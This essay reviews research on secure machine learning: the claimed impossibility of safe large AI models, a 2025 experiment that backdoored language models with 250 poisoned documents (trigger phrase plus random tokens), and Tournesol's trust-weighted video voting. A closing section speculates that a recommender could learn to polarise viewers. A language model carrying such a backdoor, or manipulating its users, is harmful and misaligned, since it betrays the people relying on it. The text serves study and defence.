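Language models learn from text written by millions of strangers, even when one company owns all the machines. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) used the field's theorems to argue that such models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Guerraoui was a co-author, as were Gupta, Hoang, Pinot, Rouault and John Stephan. They revised the paper in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

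All the world's books contain about 10¹³ words, by the paper's estimate, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade. Developers who want more data therefore turn to what users write. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google model. Some of those users are fake, and Facebook removed about six billion fake accounts in 2019.

The authors add that the most accurate models memorise their training data, which takes an enormous number of parameters. They also point out that honest people disagree about what a model should learn. Different users would complete "vaccines are" or "my name is" in different ways, which makes it harder to detect a user who is lying.

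The next step relies on the link between robust training and robust averaging from the group's 2021 paper. The authors reason that a server that can't estimate an average securely is unlikely to train a model securely. They give an example in which the two tasks are identical. If each user's error is the squared distance between the model and that user's vector, the best model is the average of the vectors.

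They then survey limits on secure averaging, which arise, like the limit on κ, because the server can't tell who is lying. If all but f of N users send the same vector, of length Δ, and the other f send its opposite, the server's error may be fΔ/(N − f) or more, whatever it outputs. For a model with 10¹² parameters, if one user in a thousand is malicious and Δ is the square root of the number of parameters, the squared error is about a million.

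A separate bound applies to differential privacy, the requirement that removing any one person's data barely change the odds of any outcome. The paper concludes from this bound that a private and accurate model would need far more users than parameters.

They finish by demanding that regulators presume large models break the law until developers prove otherwise, as makers of aircraft and medicines must prove that their products are safe. They also demand that developers observe a moratorium on large-scale deployment. The moratorium would cover any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied, user-generated data. They name the recommendation systems of YouTube and TikTok among the dangers.

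A footnote in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* attributes a long delay to Google's approval system. A New York Times report from April 2023, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, doesn't give the paper's title, but its description fits this one. According to the report, Google refused in January 2022 to let El Mhamdi, then a part-time employee, publish a critical paper, and reviewers asked for substantial changes. He refused to make them, released the paper through École Polytechnique, and resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons.

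### Does the argument hold for language models?

The step from averaging to language models is the weakest part of the argument. A method that could secure every learning problem would have to secure averaging, which is one of them, but it doesn't follow that language modelling is as hard as averaging. The bounds also measure how far the parameters are from their ideal values, whereas users care about what the model writes, and very different parameters can produce nearly the same text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that training is "unlikely" to be easier, but they write their conclusion as if they had established this.

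The large numbers also depend on the choice of scale. In the example with 10¹² parameters, a squared error of a million is an error of about 1,000 in length. The honest vectors may be a million long, which would make the error a tenth of one per cent. That could still be harmful if the attacker concentrates it in one place, as the attack that prompted Bulyan did, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that the model becomes inaccurate. The privacy bound is also small in relative terms. With a billion users, it permits an error of about a tenth of one per cent, before accounting for how strict the privacy requirement is.

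A large experiment later gave more direct evidence on poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

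The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

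This supports the warning in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* but not the reasoning behind it. The limits on averaging depend on the attacker's share, f/N. If f/N is 0.00016%, the unavoidable error is less than two millionths of Δ, and it shrinks as honest data grows. The backdoor did not weaken as honest data grew, probably because honest text never contains the trigger and so never teaches the model to respond to it differently. A theory based on the fraction of bad workers misses this kind of attack. The paper's point about memorisation explains it better, although these models had 20 training tokens per parameter and could hardly have memorised all their data.

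Anthropic describes the backdoors in the experiment as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

The study also did not establish that security must reduce accuracy. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and the researchers did not measure how a defence would affect accuracy. They suggest filtering the data and searching finished models for backdoors, neither of which has to reduce accuracy much. But filtering can miss some attacks. They cite a 2025 paper in which Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and two co-authors taught a model secret responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in its training data.

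The strongest argument for a trade-off is that a rule that discards unusual gradients would probably also discard rare but true facts. Measurements so far come from small models. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, MultiKrum only slightly reduced accuracy on images. When participants disagree, some loss is provably unavoidable under attack, but nobody has derived its size for a language model. NIST, the US standards institute, has publicised a separate proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that conventional security models can never make AI completely secure. That proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and does not concern accuracy.

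El-Mhamdi and colleagues also recommended certifying the people who supply data, ideally with one verifiable digital identity per person, which is more practical than a moratorium. This would stop an attacker from using a million fake accounts, but it would not by itself stop one real person from writing 250 documents. A system that learns from the public therefore also has to limit each contributor's influence.

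## How did this work lead to Tournesol?

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. It checks who the volunteers are and limits each one's influence on the result. The project's white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), starts from the claim that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Recommendation systems learn from what users do, and anyone with enough fake accounts can feed them false data. The white paper cites an estimate that 70% of the billion hours people spend on YouTube each day come from its recommendations, so a successful manipulation would reach a very large audience.

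No algorithm, including robust aggregation, can protect a model when most of its data sources are malicious. When honest people disagree, even a minority of attackers may be too many. Hoang and his co-authors reasoned that if the data can't be repaired afterwards, someone has to control who supplies it, so safe algorithms would need a large, secured database of human judgments. They knew of no such database and concluded that no learning algorithm could currently be safe.

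That conclusion is too strong. The group's own theorems bound the damage a minority can do, so safety is a matter of degree. The more modest conclusion, that it helps to know who supplies the data, does follow. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* applied it to language models the following year.

### Who built it

In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said Tournesol came out of "five years of discussions with my colleagues at EPFL". He and a few friends spent a year building the site in their spare time. In April 2021, they founded a nonprofit association to support it. Hoang, Rouault and El Mhamdi are among the white paper's sixteen authors, six of whom gave an EPFL address.

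Guerraoui, who is not one of the sixteen, contributed to the theory. With Hoang and others, he co-wrote three papers that the project draws on: one on the geometric median, one on a learning framework called Licchavi, and one on a voting method called Mehestan. All three discuss content moderation and recommendation, so the application seems to have influenced the theory as well. He did not co-write *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), the nine-author paper on the software that has run the site since September 2023.

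### From a few liars to many partisans

Byzantine machine learning usually assumes that most participants are honest and that the rest may do anything. In a public vote on videos, however, almost every participant wants a particular result. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) pointed out that discarding outliers in a political dispute can silence a minority, and that there is no honest majority to rely on if most people exaggerate. They looked for a strategyproof rule, under which participants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

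In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more options, the only deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous preferences is dictatorship. Other strategyproof rules are possible if one makes assumptions about what voters want, for example that each wants the outcome to be as close as possible to some ideal point.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studied this case and proposed a principle of fairness: "one voter, one vote with a unit force". Voting here is like pulling on a shared marker, with each voter pulling towards their own ideal point. Under averaging, a voter pulls harder the farther away that point is. Under the geometric median, everyone pulls equally hard, and the marker stops where the forces cancel out. On a line, this is the ordinary median,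 and a voter who wants a higher result gains nothing by exaggerating, because a more extreme vote pulls no harder.

With two or more dimensions, a voter can still gain by pulling the result in a misleading direction. In the paper's simplest example, with three voters, an honest vote leaves the result about 15% farther from the voter's ideal than a dishonest one does. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that the ratio of these two distances can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. The ratio has a limit when many voters' opinions come independently from a smooth distribution, but that limit is higher when opinion is more polarised on some questions than on others. Voters then gain by shifting their votes towards the more polarised questions, and if everyone does so, reported opinion becomes more polarised than real opinion.

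Licchavi applies the same principle to personalised federated learning by limiting how strongly each user's model can pull the shared model along each coordinate. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that this limit doesn't always make honesty a user's best strategy, but proved that it does if, among other conditions, the system can fit each coordinate of a user's model separately.

### How comparisons become scores

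A contributor to Tournesol chooses two videos and moves a slider to show which one the site should recommend more widely. Nine optional questions cover qualities such as reliability and clarity. In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently and may overuse the extremes.

The first version of the site used the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that someone prefers one item to another depends on the difference between their scores. The model was designed for wins and losses. A slider left in the middle therefore had no effect, although the contributor had just said that the two videos were equally good. Fageot, Farhadkhani, Hoang and Villemaud dealt with this in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023). In the form that Tournesol adopted, if two videos' scores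 differ by t, the expected position on a slider that runs from −10 to 10 is

10 · (coth t − 1/t)

This is about 3 when the scores differ by 1 and about 8 when they differ by 5. A slider in the middle now pulls the two scores together. The researchers also proved that judging a video more favourably never lowers its score, and that a single new comparison has only a limited effect on all the scores.

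The next step is to put everyone's scores on a common scale. Suppose one person scores three videos −3, −2 and 0. Another person scores the second and third videos 0 and 4, and a fourth video 6. Their scores for the two shared videos differ only in scale, since doubling the first person's scores and adding 4 gives −2, 0 and 4, which matches the second person's 0 and 4. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) developed Mehestan, a method that finds such conversions while limiting how much any one voter can distort them. They also proved that reasonable methods that normalise each person's scores separately can fail to recover an opinion that everyone shares.

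Tournesol runs on a small server, where a full update takes 40 minutes. To save time, Solidago first sets the site's scale by calibrating the scores of up to 100 of the most active contributors who have enough trust, and then fits everyone else's scores to that scale.

### Who gets how much of a vote

Accounts with a verified email address at a trusted domain, such as epfl.ch or who.int, start with full trust. Their owners can vouch for other people, but the more people they vouch for, the less trust each one receives. A fully trusted user who vouches for one friend gives that friend about 0.13 of a vote, while vouching for five friends gives each of them 0.08. Because fake accounts could vouch for more fake accounts, Hoang and colleagues proved that the whole chain of vouches starting from one account can create at most four times as much trust as that account has.

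People whom nobody has vouched for still get a small vote. For each video, Solidago gives them two votes to share, plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who judged it. If ten fully trusted people and 100 strangers judge a video publicly, the strangers share three votes, or 0.03 each. A thousand strangers would share the same three votes. This is a sensible defence against a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake accounts to gain influence, because it doesn't completely exclude honest people who have only a Gmail address.

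### Combining the scores

Many videos have only a few judges, which makes the ordinary median unsafe. If the only person who has scored a video is an attacker, the median is whatever the attacker says. Allouah and colleagues therefore proposed a regularised median, the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σₙ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from voter n. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero, and each voter pulls against it with one unit of force. L is the farthest that one full vote can move the result. Tournesol uses L = 0.1, which gives these results:

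| Scores from people with one full vote each | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people give 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ten people give 2 and one gives −1000 | about −89 | 2 | 0.9 |
| One person gives −1000 and nobody else votes | −1000 | −1000 | −0.1 |
| Twenty people give 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, ten voters together pull up with a force of 10 and the spring pulls back with a force of 10z, so the result settles at 1.0. The eleventh voter reduces the upward force to 9, however extreme that voter's score is. The disadvantage is that ten voters who agree completely get only half the score they asked for, and it takes twenty to get all of it.

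Tournesol converts the results to a scale from −100 to 100 and recommends only videos that score at least 20. Two full votes can raise a result by at most 0.2, which becomes 19.6 on this scale, so a recommendation needs at least three contributors. Without trusted judges, strangers never share more than two votes, so they can't directly push a video over the threshold, however many accounts they create.

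The live site uses a lower quantile, α = 0.2, instead of the median, because Hoang and colleagues wanted to favour videos that most people find acceptable. At this quantile, scores below the result have four times the weight of scores above it. (The definition printed in *Solidago* reverses these weights, which would favour divisive videos, but the proof in its appendix uses the weights given here.) If 60 people with full votes give a video 2 and 40 give it −2, the regularised median is 2, but the regularised quantile is −2.

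When the researchers varied the quantile α on 484 much-compared videos, those that fell furthest in the ranking were about politics or other polarising subjects, such as eating meat. But a low quantile also lets a smaller organised group push a video down the ranking. When many people vote, the group needs only a little over a fifth of the votes, compared with half under the median.

### Tests and use

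By the time of the 2024 paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. The average of about 19 comparisons per user is probably misleading, since a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings in 2021. The experiment on α used the 484 videos in the public data that had at least 100 comparisons from ten or more people. The typical video has far fewer comparisons, so its score depends heavily on the spring.

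Hoang and colleagues also tested Solidago on simulated data with 30 users and 50 items, running each setting 100 times. Trustworthy users had broadly similar tastes, and untrustworthy ones scored everything the opposite way. With L = 0.1, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were untrustworthy, partly because of the trust system. When most users were trustworthy, larger values of L gave more accurate scores because they let the majority move the results further.

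These tests are encouraging, but the attacks were mild. The attackers only reversed the honest opinion, whereas the group's earlier theory assumes attackers who know everything and choose the most harmful response. The listed test settings also use the regularised median, so the tests don't show how the lower quantile performs under attack.

The project was still active in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 Tournesol updated its Chrome extension, which shows the site's recommendations on YouTube's home page. It updated the Firefox version, whose listing shows 1,968 users, on 7 May 2026.

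Comparing two videos takes more effort than rating one, since contributors have to keep both in mind. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a site should collect both comparisons and ratings. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed budget of effort, combining the two worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the software gave priority to comparing those items. This is probably because ratings identify the good items with little effort but can't separate those that all get top marks. Guerraoui is not one of the authors, who work at EPFL, the Tournesol association and a laboratory in Grenoble.

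### What the project has not solved

In 2021 Hoang and colleagues expected young, male, technically minded people to be overrepresented among contributors, and the 2024 paper still described large biases as likely. The white paper proposed giving more voting power to people from underrepresented groups. *Solidago* suggested predicting how people who don't take part would have voted, but warned that this would give attackers a reason to claim they belong to an underrepresented group. The email rule probably makes the bias worse, because people at universities and international organisations are more likely to have an address that gets full trust.

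The project chooses the trusted domains by hand. According to the white paper, this does not rule out fake accounts and leaves most people out. Vouching and giving strangers small votes have reduced this exclusion. But trust still begins with these domains, so an attacker who took over one could create many accounts with full votes.

The guarantee of honesty is also incomplete. According to the white paper, the theorem about Licchavi "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, mainly because it requires questions about one coordinate at a time. On Tournesol each video is a coordinate, and every comparison involves two. Solidago introduced another difficulty by giving uncertain scores less influence. The influence of such a score grows as it moves away from the result, so a contributor can gain a little by exaggerating. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have proofs for individual parts of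 the system but no security guarantee for the whole.

They also did not carry out a formal user study. They report that several active users thought the new software interpreted their judgments much better, and they leave measuring whether Tournesol changes what people watch to future work. The paper therefore gives evidence that the scores resist some kinds of manipulation, but no evidence that the site improves what people watch.

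### Does it matter for AI alignment?

*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* appeared about a month after the site opened to contributors. It was a post for researchers in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want). Its author reported that Hoang thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of becoming as generally capable as a person within about ten years. The author thought this less likely than Hoang did, but worth discussing. A system that maximises viewing time might learn to change its viewers, for example by making them more polarised so that they seek out more political videos.

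In the comments, one reader doubted that advertising would pay for a much larger model, but became less sure after working through the numbers. The same reader argued that a company trying to build general AI would succeed long before YouTube, and the author agreed. The most general AI systems since then have come from companies that set out to build them, which supports this objection.

The author's other argument, which doesn't depend on YouTube, is that a large collection of human judgments, including mistakes and attacks, could help researchers test methods for teaching AI systems what people value. The format suits this purpose, since developers already train language models on people's comparisons. But contributors answer a narrow question, whether a video deserves a wide audience, and they are an unrepresentative group. Both the white paper and *Solidago* leave the training of language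 models on Tournesol's data to future research.
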